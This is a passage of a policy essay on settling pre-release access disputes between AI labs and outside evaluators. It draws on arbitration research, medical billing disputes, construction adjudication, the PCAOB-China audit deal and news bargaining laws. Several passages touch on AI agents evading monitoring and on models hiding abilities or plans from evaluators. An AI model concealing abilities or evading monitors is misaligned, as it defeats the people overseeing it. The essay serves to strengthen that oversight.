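The right-hand sides are identical, so F must equal 1 − F, and both must be one half. Each side therefore has an even chance of winning, and the midpoint of the offers is m. Putting one half into either equation gives b − a = 1/f. The height of a normal curve at its mean is 1/(s√(2π)), so:

b − a = s√(2π) ≈ 2.5s

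Each offer is about 1.25s from m. If m is six weeks and s is one week, the lab offers about 4.75 weeks and the evaluator asks for about 7.25. Asking for another half a day (0.1 weeks) would gain the evaluator 0.05 weeks on average, because it wins half the time. It would also lower the evaluator's chance of winning by two percentage points. Because the offers are about 2.5 weeks apart, the evaluator would lose 0.05 weeks on average from that, which cancels the gain.

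The offers move further apart as the arbitrator becomes less predictable. If s is two weeks, they move to about 3.5 and 8.5 weeks. A precise standard for access would therefore make final offers more moderate.

Even moderate final offers can be risky for an evaluator. In the example with s at one week, both rules give six weeks on average if a conventional arbitrator ignores the offers. But if a test shorter than five weeks is useless, the conventional arbitrator would award too little in about 16 percent of cases, while the final-offer arbitrator would choose 4.75 weeks in half of them. Final offers do rule out the most extreme awards. The conventional arbitrator has about a 7 percent chance of awarding less than four and a half weeks, which a final-offer arbitrator can't do unless one side proposes it.

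An evaluator that understood this risk would ask for less. Suppose the lab's offer stays at 4.75 weeks, and the value of a test lasting five weeks or more is proportional to its length. The evaluator's best request is about 5.6 weeks instead of 7.25. The arbitrator chooses that request about 80 percent of the time, but the average award falls from 6 weeks to about 5.4, a better result for the lab only because the evaluator has more to lose.

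### Do final offers lead to more agreements?

Supporters of final-offer arbitration expect the parties to settle because each fears losing outright. IZA World of Labor's *Alternative dispute resolution* calls the evidence mixed, partly because real procedures with the same name can follow different rules. Laboratory experiments avoid that problem.

Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990) ran the best-known experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, published in *Econometrica* in 1992. Pairs of volunteers bargained over how to divide a sum of money and could revise their demands until they agreed or ran out of time. If they didn't agree, a computer acting as arbitrator drew a "fair" award at random. In the conventional version, it imposed that award. In the final-offer version, it chose whichever offer was closer to the award. Both versions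 drew awards from the same distribution, so differences in arbitrators' views could not affect the comparison. Another version had no arbitrator, and pairs that failed to agree got nothing.

Volunteers reached agreement most often when they would get nothing without one. Final-offer arbitration produced at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration, although Stevens had hoped it would produce fewer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*, Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024) found that the dispute rate was 10 percentage points higher with final offers. Ashenfelter and colleagues also found fewer disputes when the conventional arbitrator was less predictable, presumably because some volunteers disliked the risk.

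Dickinson pointed out a weakness in this comparison. Volunteers in the conventional version saw 100 of the arbitrator's past awards, while those in the final-offer version saw past pairs of offers and which one had won, so the two groups may have formed different ideas of how unpredictable the arbitrator was. Dickinson gave everyone the same information and had 48 pairs of students bargain over $2 in each of 20 rounds, five under each of four procedures. Final offers again led to more disputes, but the difference was statistically weak and could not be distinguished from chance in one analysis.

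Dickinson attributes this to excessive optimism. In related experiments where the true average was 500, the two sides expected fair awards of 466 and 524 on average, each leaning in its own favour. A party that expects the arbitrator to agree with it sees little reason to fear final offers. The students' offers were about 2.5 standard deviations apart, as the theory predicts. But the students made similar offers under the other arbitration rules, so they probably weren't doing Brams and Merrill's calculation.

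Kritikos made a more serious objection to these experiments. Their arbitrators drew awards at random, so nobody could influence them, and the chilling effect that Stevens wanted to cure could not occur. Kritikos used people as arbitrators instead and got the opposite result. The table compares final offers with conventional arbitration in each experiment.

| Experiment | Arbitrator | Disputes under final offers |
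|---|---|---|
| Ashenfelter and colleagues | Computer | 10 percentage points more |
| Dickinson | Computer | About 5 to 7 points more, including a follow-up study |
| Kritikos | People | Fewer; about a third of conventional negotiations ended in dispute |
| Dorobiala and colleagues, offers due after talks end | Computer | 15 points more |
| Dorobiala and colleagues, offers due before talks end | Computer | 4 points fewer |

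The last two rows are the most useful for designing a procedure. Dorobiala and colleagues gave one side private information about the case, a setup closer to a dispute between a lab and an evaluator. When the sides exchanged final offers first and could still settle afterwards, they had about as few disputes as under conventional arbitration. The American Arbitration Association's default rules work this way, with offers due two weeks before the hearing. An access procedure could leave a few days for talks after the exchange.

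Private information also makes final offers less fair to the side that lacks it. The lab knows what its records contain and how much a given form of access would reveal, while the evaluator has to guess. The lab should therefore have to disclose basic facts, such as which checkpoints and logs exist, before either side submits an offer.

A higher dispute rate isn't always bad. In the experiments, when there was no arbitrator, both sides lost everything if they failed to agree. But in an access dispute, most of the immediate loss falls on the evaluator, since the lab can often release its model anyway. An arbitrator would therefore hear some disputes in which the evaluator would otherwise have accepted poor terms.

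### Final offers in medical billing

The largest current test of final-offer arbitration comes from American healthcare. The No Surprises Act protects privately insured patients from certain bills from doctors and hospitals outside their insurer's network. If the insurer and the provider can't negotiate a fee, a private arbitration firm chooses one side's offer. One benchmark for that choice is the median fee in the insurer's contracts with in-network providers.

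The government expected about 22,000 disputes a year. Providers filed about 2.6 million in 2025, nearly 120 times as many, according to Hoadley and Watts's *Spending On IDR Process Pushes No Surprises Act Costs*. Providers filed another 1.75 million in the first half of 2026. The latest detailed figures are in the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services' *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files*.

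| | January to June 2025 | July to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes filed | 1,186,812 | 1,372,563 |
| Decisions on payment | 1,082,247 | 1,145,039 |
| Decisions that providers won | 88% | 85% |
| Decisions within 30 business days | 37% | 62% |
| Decisions by default, because one side did not submit an offer or pay its fees | 22% | 17% |

Hoadley and Watts report that the median time to a decision fell from 96 days in the third quarter of 2024 to 25 days in the last quarter of 2025. But many decisions still miss the deadline, which CMS blames mainly on the work of checking whether each dispute is eligible. Arbitrators rejected 19 percent of disputes as ineligible in the second half of 2025.

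In 2025, the median award was 445 percent of the benchmark when providers won and 105 percent when insurers won. A tenth of the providers' awards were more than 17 times the benchmark. *No Surprises Act Arbitration Added $8.39B in 2025 Plan Obligations* (Atta, 2026) reports that the year's arbitration awards added an estimated $8.39 billion to what employer health plans owed, or about 63 cents per $100 of plan costs.

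These results look very different from the model, in which each side wins half the time. Insurers tend to offer roughly the benchmark, even though they usually lose. Suppose the benchmark for a service is $100, the insurer offers $105 and the provider asks for $445. An arbitrator who thinks $300 is fair has to award $445, because it is closer, but could award $300 under conventional arbitration. When one side keeps making offers that the arbitrator considers too low, final-offer arbitration gives the other side more than the arbitrator thinks it deserves.

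Some arbitration firms attribute the high awards to defaults and incomplete submissions. Defaults can't be the main reason, because providers also won 84 percent of the non-default decisions in the second half of 2025. Incomplete submissions could still explain part of the gap.

The choice of arbitrator may matter more than how the arbitrator decides. In the last quarter of 2025, one arbitration firm ruled for providers in 99.4 percent of its cases and another in 54.5 percent. Providers get the first say in choosing the firm, firms earn a fee for each eligible dispute, and the firms that favoured providers most received the most cases. Hoadley and Watts suspect that this gives firms a reason to please providers. The pattern fits their suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the firms may have heard different kinds of cases.

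The flood of billing disputes probably wouldn't recur with access disputes, since there are only a few frontier labs and qualified evaluators. Filing a billing dispute is also cheap compared with the likely award. *Five Problems With No Surprises Act Arbitration and How to Fix Them* (Duffy and White, 2026) explains that the government cut its fee per party from $115 to $15 and expects the cut alone to raise the number of disputes by about 30 percent. Even so, only about 6 percent of eligible claims went to arbitration in 2024, according to an insurers' trade group.

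The Act also provides no comparison with conventional arbitration, so its problems are weak evidence against final-offer arbitration. They are better evidence against letting one side choose an arbitrator who depends on that side for future work.

### Choosing between whole packages

A medical bill has one number in dispute, while an access agreement has at least four terms. Suppose a lab claims that neither the model it is about to release nor the version its staff already use has hidden hacking abilities, and an evaluator wants to test this. The table shows each side's final offer and what the arbitrator thinks is right after hearing the experts. The number after each offer is the arbitrator's score for how far the offer is from that judgment, from 0 (identical) to 10.

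| Term | Lab's offer | Evaluator's offer | Arbitrator's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The release version only (6) | Both versions (0) | Both versions |
| Access level | Queries and reasoning text (4) | A copy of the weights on the evaluator's servers (9) | Activations, which the evaluator reads on the lab's servers |
| Time | Three weeks (7) | Seven weeks (2) | Six weeks |
| Publication | The lab can remove anything non-public (8) | The lab can remove only secrets it can justify (0) | The lab can remove only secrets it can justify |
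| Total | 25 | 11 | |

Under conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can impose the terms in the last column. An arbitrator who gave the offers' midpoint as much weight as the figure in that column would award five and a half weeks instead of six. Access level has no obvious midpoint, so the arbitrator has to design a term that neither side proposed. That term might not work in practice, so both sides need a chance to criticise it before it is imposed, as the Apple patent case showed.

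If the arbitrator has to choose a whole package, the evaluator wins 11 to 25, and a copy of the lab's weights leaves the building. The arbitrator considers this term seriously wrong, but the evaluator's good offers on the other three terms outweigh it. An evaluator that expected this could be generous on small points and hide one extreme demand among them. The lab could do the same with a clause that lets it censor the report. An arbitrator who refuses to let the weights leave has to choose the lab's package, which gives the evaluator only three weeks and leaves it unable to test half the claim.

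The arbitrator could avoid this by choosing the better offer on each term. The evaluator would win on scope, time and publication, and the lab on access level. No single choice would look unreasonable, but together they would produce a poor evaluation. The evaluator would have seven weeks and broad freedom to publish, but not the activations it needs to look for a hidden ability.

Deciding each term separately also loses trade-offs. Suppose the two sides privately value two of the terms as follows.

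| Change | Gain to the evaluator | Cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks instead of three | 8 | 3 |
| Narrow redactions instead of broad ones | 4 | 7 |

If the evaluator wins on redactions and the lab wins on time, the evaluator gains 4 points and the lab loses 7. If the evaluator wins on time and the lab wins on redactions, the evaluator gains 8 and the lab loses only 3, so both prefer the second outcome. An arbitrator who decides the terms one by one could easily miss it, because neither side wants to admit which term it would give up. Bolton and Katok describe the same problem in wage disputes, where an arbitrator may struggle to learn what each side wants. Having each side offer a whole package helps, because each can make its offer look reasonable by conceding the points it cares about least.

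But the public, which has no say in this swap, would learn less about the model. A trade-off between the parties is a good reason to choose a package only if it doesn't leave other people worse off.

### Terms to fix beforehand

Before either side submits an offer, a framework agreement or statute should therefore fix the terms on which a single bad result would be serious, however good the rest of the package is.

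This group includes security minimums, such as keeping the weights on the lab's servers and letting the lab inspect the environment used for hacking tests. An arbitrator shouldn't be able to trade any of these for a longer test or a better report.

The evaluator and the public need minimums as well. The lab shouldn't be able to veto a conclusion, and the evaluator should always have the right to disclose limitations. The minimum time could be the shortest period in which independent experts think a competent evaluator could finish the test. If they say five weeks, neither side can offer less, so the arbitrator can't award 4.75 weeks, which would be useless to the evaluator.

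The arbitrator would reject any package that doesn't meet a minimum, but would give the side that submitted it a day or two to correct it. Otherwise, one side's drafting mistake could give the other side everything it asked for.

In the example, the evaluator would have to drop its demand for a copy of the weights and could ask to read activations on the lab's servers instead. Its total score would fall from 11 to 2. The lab would have to offer at least five weeks, but it would still lose if it kept its narrow scope, shallow access and broad redactions. If the lab moved towards the evaluator on those terms, the two sides might be close enough to settle in the remaining days of talks.

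For the remaining terms, letting the arbitrator decide freely and give written reasons seems safer than making them choose between the two sides' packages. The experiments give little reason to expect final offers to produce more settlements, and an arbitrator with technical knowledge who is free to decide can combine the terms into an evaluation that works. Final offers suit a term that varies along a single scale and can't be set so low that the evaluation fails, such as each side's share of the computing costs. Australia's news bargaining code, for example, uses final offers to set payments.

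## Getting a decision before release and making it hold

A ruling on access is of little use for a pre-release test if it comes after the release. Most of the tribunals that set terms in other fields are far too slow for this. A state telephone commission can take nine months, and Optis and Apple have been in court since 2019. The ASCAP and BMI rate court can make up for a delay by backdating a fee, but a late ruling can't restore a missed pre-release test. An evaluator needs a decision within days, and the lab needs a reason to obey it.

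### Methods of fast decision

The British construction industry has long used quick binding decisions, because a builder waiting for payment can go bankrupt before a trial. The statutory rule, *Right to refer disputes to adjudication* (2006), lets either party to a construction contract start an adjudication at any time. The contract must allow the adjudicator to take up the dispute within seven days. The adjudicator then has 28 days to decide, up to 42 if the party that brought the dispute agrees, or longer if both parties agree. The adjudicator can investigate the facts without waiting for the parties to present them. If a contract doesn't meet these requirements, the *Scheme for Construction Contracts (England and Wales) Regulations 1998* supplies a default procedure, so a powerful client can't use the contract to avoid adjudication.

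*2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* (Nazzini and Godhe, 2024) counted a record 2,264 referrals in the year to April 2024. It also surveyed 166 people who work in the field. Nearly half said a case typically took 29 to 42 days from referral, 16 percent said 28 days, and 32 percent said more than 42. The median answer for the adjudicator's total fee was between £12,001 and £14,000.

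Losing parties usually comply with an adjudicator's decision. Just over half of the respondents said that none of the past year's adjudicated disputes had gone on to court or arbitration, and another 18 percent put the share below 5 percent. Some losing parties do resist, and since October 2011 England's specialist construction court has issued 219 reported judgments on whether to enforce an adjudicator's decision. It enforced the decision in full in 169 cases and in part in seven, and refused to enforce it in 43.

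The court mainly checks whether the adjudicator had authority and followed a fair procedure, so these refusals don't measure how often adjudicators got the answer wrong. High compliance doesn't prove that adjudicators are usually right either, because many companies that lose a dispute over £200,000 would probably rather pay than fund a second case.

If a client misses the deadline for disputing a bill, English courts also let the contractor claim the full amount, and the client must pay it before starting an adjudication about what the work was worth. Lawyers call these "smash-and-grab" claims, and 63 percent of respondents named them as the most common kind. If an access procedure imposes automatic penalties for missed deadlines, the parties will probably use similar tactics.

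A standing dispute board saves the time it takes to find someone to decide a dispute and explain the project to them. On large engineering projects, the client and the contractor often appoint one or three experts at the start. The board reads progress reports, visits the site regularly, and rules on disputes as they arise. Rulings can still be slow, since the widely used FIDIC contracts, from an international federation of consulting engineers, give the board 84 days to rule. A standing board for AI evaluations would be useful mainly because its members could pass security checks and learn how a lab's systems work months before a dispute.

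Emergency arbitrators are faster. Appointing a full tribunal can take weeks, so many arbitration institutions will name one person to handle an urgent request in the meantime. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce gives that person five days to decide, and the International Chamber of Commerce gives them 15. The emergency arbitrator issues an interim order, which applies until the tribunal changes it or makes a final decision on the dispute.

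An applicant usually has to show that waiting would cause harm a later award couldn't repair. An evaluator could often show this when a release is only a few weeks away. But the lab could reply that access is irreversible too, because an evaluator can't forget what it has read. The procedure also requires an existing arbitration agreement, and courts in some countries are reluctant to enforce an emergency arbitrator's order.

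### What a later decision can correct

Mistakes are tolerable in construction adjudication because most disputes are about money. If an adjudicator awards a contractor too much, a court can later order the contractor to pay some of it back, provided the contractor is still solvent. Mistakes about some access terms, but not all, can also be corrected later. The table shows what happens if a quick decision turns out to be wrong.

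| Term | Harm from wrongly granting it | Harm from wrongly refusing it | Sensible interim order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping all checkpoints and logs | Storage costs | The evidence may be gone | The lab keeps everything |
| More time before release | Lost sales | No adequate test before release | Testing starts at once on the agreed terms |
| Raw reasoning text | The evaluator learns some secrets | The evaluator may miss a hidden plan | The evaluator reads it on the lab's computers, without copying |
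| A copy of the weights | A leak that nobody can undo | A less convenient test | The weights stay with the lab |
| Publishing a disputed passage | The secret is out for good | Readers wait | The passage stays out for now, with a note |
| The lab paying for computing power | The evaluator repays it | The lab repays the evaluator | The lab pays for now |

The lab should have to preserve its records from the first day, since this takes little effort and reveals nothing. Without such an order, the lab's routine deletion of old logs could make the dispute pointless.

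If the decider is unsure whether the evaluator needs the raw reasoning text, it should usually allow supervised reading, because a missed pre-release test can't be made up after release. But if it is unsure whether a sentence reveals a trade secret, it should usually hold the sentence back, because the evaluator can still publish it later. The exception is a passage that users need immediately, such as a warning about a dangerous fault, which the decider should rule on first.

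The decider should also be more willing to grant extra testing time before an open-weight release, because the lab can't take back weights once it has published them. A lab that runs the model on its own servers can still switch it off if a late test finds a serious problem.

### A timetable for a release in six weeks

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on a Monday, six weeks from today. It has agreed to let an evaluator test the model with ordinary queries, but they disagree about access to raw reasoning text and internal logs, and about how long the test should last. The evaluator needs 20 business days, the EU code's benchmark, to test the model with whatever access it gets.

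Construction adjudication rules would be too slow. They allow seven days to refer the dispute to an adjudicator and 28 days for a decision, which would leave the evaluator one week before the release. With the 14-day extension, the decision would come a week after the release. The timetable below gives the decider one week and assumes the two sides agreed on the decider in advance.

| Day | What happens |
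|---|---|
| 0 (Monday) | The evaluator sends its disputed requests to the lab and the decider, and names the safety claim it wants to test. Testing starts on the agreed terms, and the lab must preserve its records. |
| 2 | The lab replies. It lists the checkpoints and logs that exist and proposes an alternative to each request it rejects. |
| 3 | The decider hears both sides and their technical experts. |
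| 4 | The decider sends both sides a draft decision. |
| 7 | Both sides comment by noon, and the decider issues a binding decision with short reasons. |
| 8–35 | The evaluator tests the model for 20 business days with the access ordered. |
| 37 | The evaluator gives the lab its draft report and a one-page summary for the public. |
| 39 | The decider rules on any secrets in the summary, and the evaluator publishes it. |
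| 42 | The lab's planned release date |
| 56 | Deadline for the decider to rule on redactions in the full report |

The draft decision on day 4 gives the experts a chance to catch an unworkable term. A week is a tight deadline, but some emergency arbitrators have less time to decide. The decider would have to limit each side to perhaps ten pages and a half-day hearing.

The full report comes out after the release because disputes over redactions take longer to settle. The redaction test described earlier allows 13 business days, from day 37 to day 56. The public can wait two weeks for the details if it already has the evaluator's conclusion. The lab's leaders need the details sooner, so they get the complete findings before they decide whether to release the model.

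The draft report is due five days before the planned release, which is too little time to fix a serious flaw. The evaluator should therefore report any serious flaw as soon as it finds one, without waiting for day 37. The lab may still have to postpone the release, but it would have had up to four more weeks to work on the problem.

The timetable also needs a rule for late access. If the lab takes until day 12 to set up the evaluator's accounts, the 20 business days should start on day 12. The lab can then postpone the release or go ahead while the evaluator tells the public that the evaluation isn't finished. If the evaluator causes the delay, the lost time should come out of its 20 days. Otherwise, either side could gain by working slowly.

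### The delisting threat that opened China's audit files

A lab could still ignore the decision it receives on day 7. In construction, a winner who isn't paid can ask a court to enforce payment. An evaluator instead needs the lab's staff to set up accounts, find records and answer questions, and even a quick court case could use up the weeks before release. It helps if refusing has consequences for the lab that don't depend on a new lawsuit.

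The US dispute with China over audit papers is the best example of such a consequence. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, including foreign firms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022), most countries have reached agreements on these inspections since 2002, but China remained an exception. For more than a decade, American inspectors could not fully examine audits by firms in mainland China and Hong Kong.

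In 2020, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Under the Act, if Chinese authorities obstructed inspections for three years in a row, companies that used the affected auditors would lose the right to trade on US markets. The PCAOB formally found obstruction in 2021, which started the three-year count. Mondaq (2022) estimated that about $1.5 trillion in securities was at risk.

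China signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. As the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the deal explains, it had three main terms:

1. The PCAOB alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
2. Inspectors can see complete audit papers with nothing removed, and keep the information they need.
3. Inspectors can interview and take testimony from anyone who worked on the audits.

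Evaluators have asked labs for similar rights, but OpenAI's November contracts fall short on all three.

The PCAOB tested the agreement before lifting the threat. More than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting eight audits at two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. According to the December PCAOB *FACT SHEET* (2022), they deliberately included types of audit that China had previously withheld, such as those of large state-owned companies. When one firm disclosed new information on the first day, the inspectors added another audit to the list. They read thousands of unredacted pages and carried out every interview they requested. To check that they could take documents away, they asked for one batch halfway through the visit and another at the end. The board withdrew its finding of obstruction on 15 December.

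In seven of the eight audits it inspected, the PCAOB concluded that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. This doesn't mean the companies' accounts were false, and the board had found similar rates in first inspections elsewhere. But investors had relied on these audits for years while no one outside China could check them.

The board also gives a firm a year to fix problems it finds in the firm's quality controls, and publishes its criticisms only if the firm doesn't fix them. A year is too long for an AI model, but an evaluator could handle a flaw in a lab's monitoring the same way, with a deadline of a few weeks.

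The threat probably worked because it was large, it had a deadline, and the PCAOB judged for itself whether access was complete. It also fell on about 200 companies, by Rappler's (2023) count, that had a strong interest in China giving way. The board credits the Act, and it is hard to find another explanation for a concession that years of talks had failed to produce. Congress later kept up the pressure by cutting the period from three years to two.

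The agreement still needs policing. In February 2026, the head of the US securities regulator said that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming it (Roland, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). In October, the PCAOB's chairman spent four days in China and watched inspections in Shanghai (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026).

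For a lab, the closest equivalent to delisting is a delayed release. A statute or framework agreement could ban the lab from releasing a model until the evaluator has had the access the decider ordered. The lab would lose sales every day it refused access. This would give the evaluator a lot of power, so the ban should end after 20 business days of working access, whether or not the evaluator has finished.

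Fines like the EU's are less suited to a six-week deadline because the case would almost certainly last longer than the test. They may still deter refusals by labs that expect to face the same regulator next year.

### Incomplete audits and incomplete evaluations

Company auditors can apply pressure more easily, because they can refuse to give a clean opinion. They also have much stronger rights than AI evaluators. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, an auditor can see a company's accounting records at any time and require its employees to provide information and explanations. An employee who fails to answer promptly commits an offence unless answering wasn't reasonably practicable. Knowingly or recklessly misleading the auditor is also an offence.

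If the auditor still can't get enough evidence, international auditing standards require it to change its opinion based on how much the missing evidence could matter. For example, if the auditor can't inspect one of a company's 20 warehouses, it gives a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts except for the stock it couldn't check. If it can't verify most of the company's sales, it has to disclaim an opinion, meaning it reaches no conclusion on the accounts.

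When a client's managers limit the evidence an auditor can see, the auditor must first ask them to remove the limit, then take the matter to the board and look for the evidence elsewhere. If that fails and the gap is serious enough to undermine the whole audit, the auditor should resign where it can. A client therefore can't give an auditor half the records and expect a clean opinion on that half.

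The same approach would suit AI evaluations. In the earlier example of a lab that claims its agents try to evade monitoring in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, the public statement would depend on what the evaluator could examine.

| Access | Statement |
|---|---|
| A random sample of logs covering the whole period | "We found no evidence against the claim." |
| The same, but the logs for nine days are missing | "We found no evidence against the claim, except that we could not check nine days." |
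| Only transcripts that the lab selected | "We could not reach a conclusion on the claim." |

Apollo can already make statements like these at OpenAI, where it has the right to explain what it couldn't assess. Financial auditors have to make them, in standard wording that investors recognise. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may be tempted to mention a serious gap only in a footnote, and required standard wording would make that harder.

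The wording also has consequences for a company. The US securities regulator generally doesn't accept accounts from listed companies if the auditor has disclaimed an opinion or qualified it because of missing evidence, so a company has to give the auditor what it needs or risk being delisted. No similar rule applies to AI models, so a lab can release one even after an evaluator reports that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

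Large customers could provide some of the missing pressure on labs. If a government or a bank bought only models with a completed evaluation, the lab would lose business each time an evaluator had to disclaim. The lab could also be required to print the evaluator's statement next to its own safety claim. Either measure could work within days and without a court, but customers who want the newest model may not wait for a complete evaluation.

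### When a company withdraws instead

All of these penalties depend on the company wanting to stay in the market, but it may prefer to leave. For example, when Australia introduced a news bargaining code in 2021 to make large platforms pay news publishers, Meta responded by blocking news there. GZERO Media's *Meta makes good on news blackout threat* reports that Meta restored access after the government amended the code.

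Canada passed a similar law, the Online News Act, in 2023, and Meta blocked news there too. Google had threatened to do the same but agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year. The companies may have acted differently because a search engine is noticeably worse without news, while Facebook can do without it. When Meta declined to renew its Australian news deals in 2024, it said people "don't come to Facebook for news and political content", according to The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy*.

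Murray (2026) reports in *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook's news blackout remains* that Meta was still blocking news in Canada in early November 2026. An article in Policy Options (2026) argues that short videos and influencers' commentary have largely replaced reported news on Meta's platforms, and that the government should repeal the Act. Publishers have lost an audience and received no compensation from Meta.

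The government's position seems to have softened. In January, it had "no intention" of repealing or changing the Act (Osman and Patriquin, 2026, *Ottawa won’t change Online News Act, despite U.S. objections*). By November, the culture minister had admitted that the Act and a related law on streaming "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped they would" (howardalaw, 2026, *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*). The minister wouldn't discuss any talks with Meta (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal*).

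Meta hopes to restore news by the end of the year as part of a trade deal between Canada and the United States. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, expects Meta to return only if it doesn't have to pay, which would require Canada to repeal the Act or change it heavily while Meta is still withholding news.

Australia took a different approach in August 2026, when parliament passed a charge that applies to large platforms whether or not they carry news. The country's old code let a platform avoid its obligations by removing news, as the Prime Minister of Australia's *Consultation on the News Bargaining Incentive now open* (2026) acknowledged. The Australian Taxation Office says the charge covers companies that run significant social media or search services and earn more than A$250 million a year from digital advertising in Australia. IBFD's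 *Australia passes law to levy tech giants that fail to pay* gives the final rate as 2.75 percent, although Reuters' *Australia Passes Law To Levy Tech Giants* (2026) reported 2.5 percent when the law passed.

A platform can reduce the charge by making deals with at least eight news businesses, but no single deal can offset more than a quarter of it. At IBFD's rate, a platform with A$1 billion in relevant revenue would owe A$27.5 million, and one deal could offset at most about A$6.9 million of that. The Australian Government passes whatever it collects to the news industry. Meta can no longer avoid the charge by blocking news, and would have to give up enough of its Australian advertising business to fall below the threshold.

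A lab could also avoid an access ruling by keeping its model out of the country that enforces it. Meta did something similar in 2024, when it withheld new versions of its Llama models from the EU and blamed the regulatory environment. A lab would lose more by leaving a market than Meta lost by blocking news, because AI models are the lab's main product. The EU is probably large enough to make most labs hesitate to leave, but a small country acting alone would be in much the same position as Canada. Keeping a model out of a country would also only partly protect its residents, because criminals elsewhere could still use the model against them.

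The lab could instead keep the model for its own staff. It would lose sales, but the model could still write code and help build its successor. A rule that applies only at release would not cover this use, even though the dangers Apollo worries about would remain. The duty to give access should therefore begin when the lab starts relying on the model internally, and the decision timetable should also count back from that date.

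Legislators could also copy Australia and charge labs on their revenue in a country unless evaluators had completed tests of their most capable models, including those in internal use. A lab couldn't avoid this charge by holding back a single model. But money is a poorer substitute here than it is for news, because Australia's charge still helps to fund journalism, while a lab's payment would leave everyone just as uncertain about whether its model is safe. The charge would have to be far higher than the cost of the evaluation, or a rich lab might choose to pay it to keep evaluators out.

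## Who should decide: comparing the candidates

A one-week timetable works only if someone suitable is ready to decide on the first day. The lab's board, a private expert, a court, or a standards body that three labs want to set up could decide.

Five questions help compare the candidates. Is the decider independent of both sides, and are those who appoint and pay it independent too? Does it understand the technology well enough to judge what a test needs? Can it read a lab's secrets without leaking them? Can it rule within about a week? Can it make the lab comply? The ratings below are rough judgments, and a better design could change many of them.

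| Decider | Independence | Technical competence | Keeping secrets | Speed | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's board committee | Weak | Fair | Strong | Fair | Strong, within its own lab |
| An expert named in the contract | Fair | Strong | Fair | Strong | Fair, if the lab has signed |
| An industry standards body | Weak | Strong | Fair | Unknown | Weak so far |
| A private arbitration panel | Strong | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair, if the lab has signed |
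| A government AI institute | Fair | Strong | Strong | Fair | Weak |
| A regulator | Fair | Fair | Strong | Fair | Strong |
| A court | Strong | Weak | Fair | Weak | Strong |

### The lab's own board

A board committee rates well on power because the lab's staff already take orders from the board. If the committee sides with the evaluator, the accounts can work the next day. But the evaluator can't make the committee use that power, which is the weakness of Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI. The lab's management has the same advantages but even less independence, since it would be reviewing its own refusal.

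More labs will soon have such a committee under the White House accord. However, IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that nobody had yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the companies' new internal controls must monitor. A committee ruling on an access request would therefore find little in the accord to apply.

The committee is a sensible place to take a dispute first, with a deadline of a day or two. After that, the evaluator needs someone outside the lab to decide.

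### Private experts and arbitrators

An expert named in the contract can start immediately and probably understands the technology better than any judge. Finding an independent one is harder, because most people who understand frontier models have worked for a lab or an evaluator, or may do so soon. For example, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, had 13 writers, one of whom has since joined Anthropic and another of whom works at Transluce. One of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

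The lab usually has more jobs and future appointments to offer than the evaluator, so an expert may be tempted to please it. The contract can reduce this temptation with a fixed term that neither side can cut short, a fee that doesn't depend on the outcome, and a ban on working for either side for a year afterwards.

The arbitration panel's ratings are for a panel of lawyers from outside AI. Lawyers without ties to either side are easy to find, but they would need help understanding why reading a model's activations is less risky for the lab than copying its weights. AI researchers would understand this, but it would be harder to find ones without ties. A single arbitrator would suit most disputes before a release, because three people take longer to schedule than one.

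Arbitration and expert determination both need the lab's consent. Once the lab has signed an agreement, an arbitration award is easier to enforce than an expert's decision, especially abroad, because enforcing an expert's decision usually requires suing for breach of contract.

Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, prefer a lighter method for disputes over the scope or burden of access requests. They recommend rapid escalation and independent mediation. If the lab refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should treat the refusal as evidence against the lab's claim (an "adverse inference"). The lab could contest this in arbitration.

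An adverse inference works quickly and leaves the lab in control of its secrets, but it puts little pressure on a lab that doesn't care what the auditor concludes. Some refusals also have innocent explanations, so an auditor who drew the inference too readily would soon lose credibility.

### The labs' planned standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei and Altman broadly agreed. All three wanted outside testing and a body that could set standards, certify compliance and limit access to systems it considered too dangerous.

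The labs first wanted the government to oversee this body. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first. A White House official similarly told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that the companies had the most expertise and needed to reach a consensus on what they wanted.

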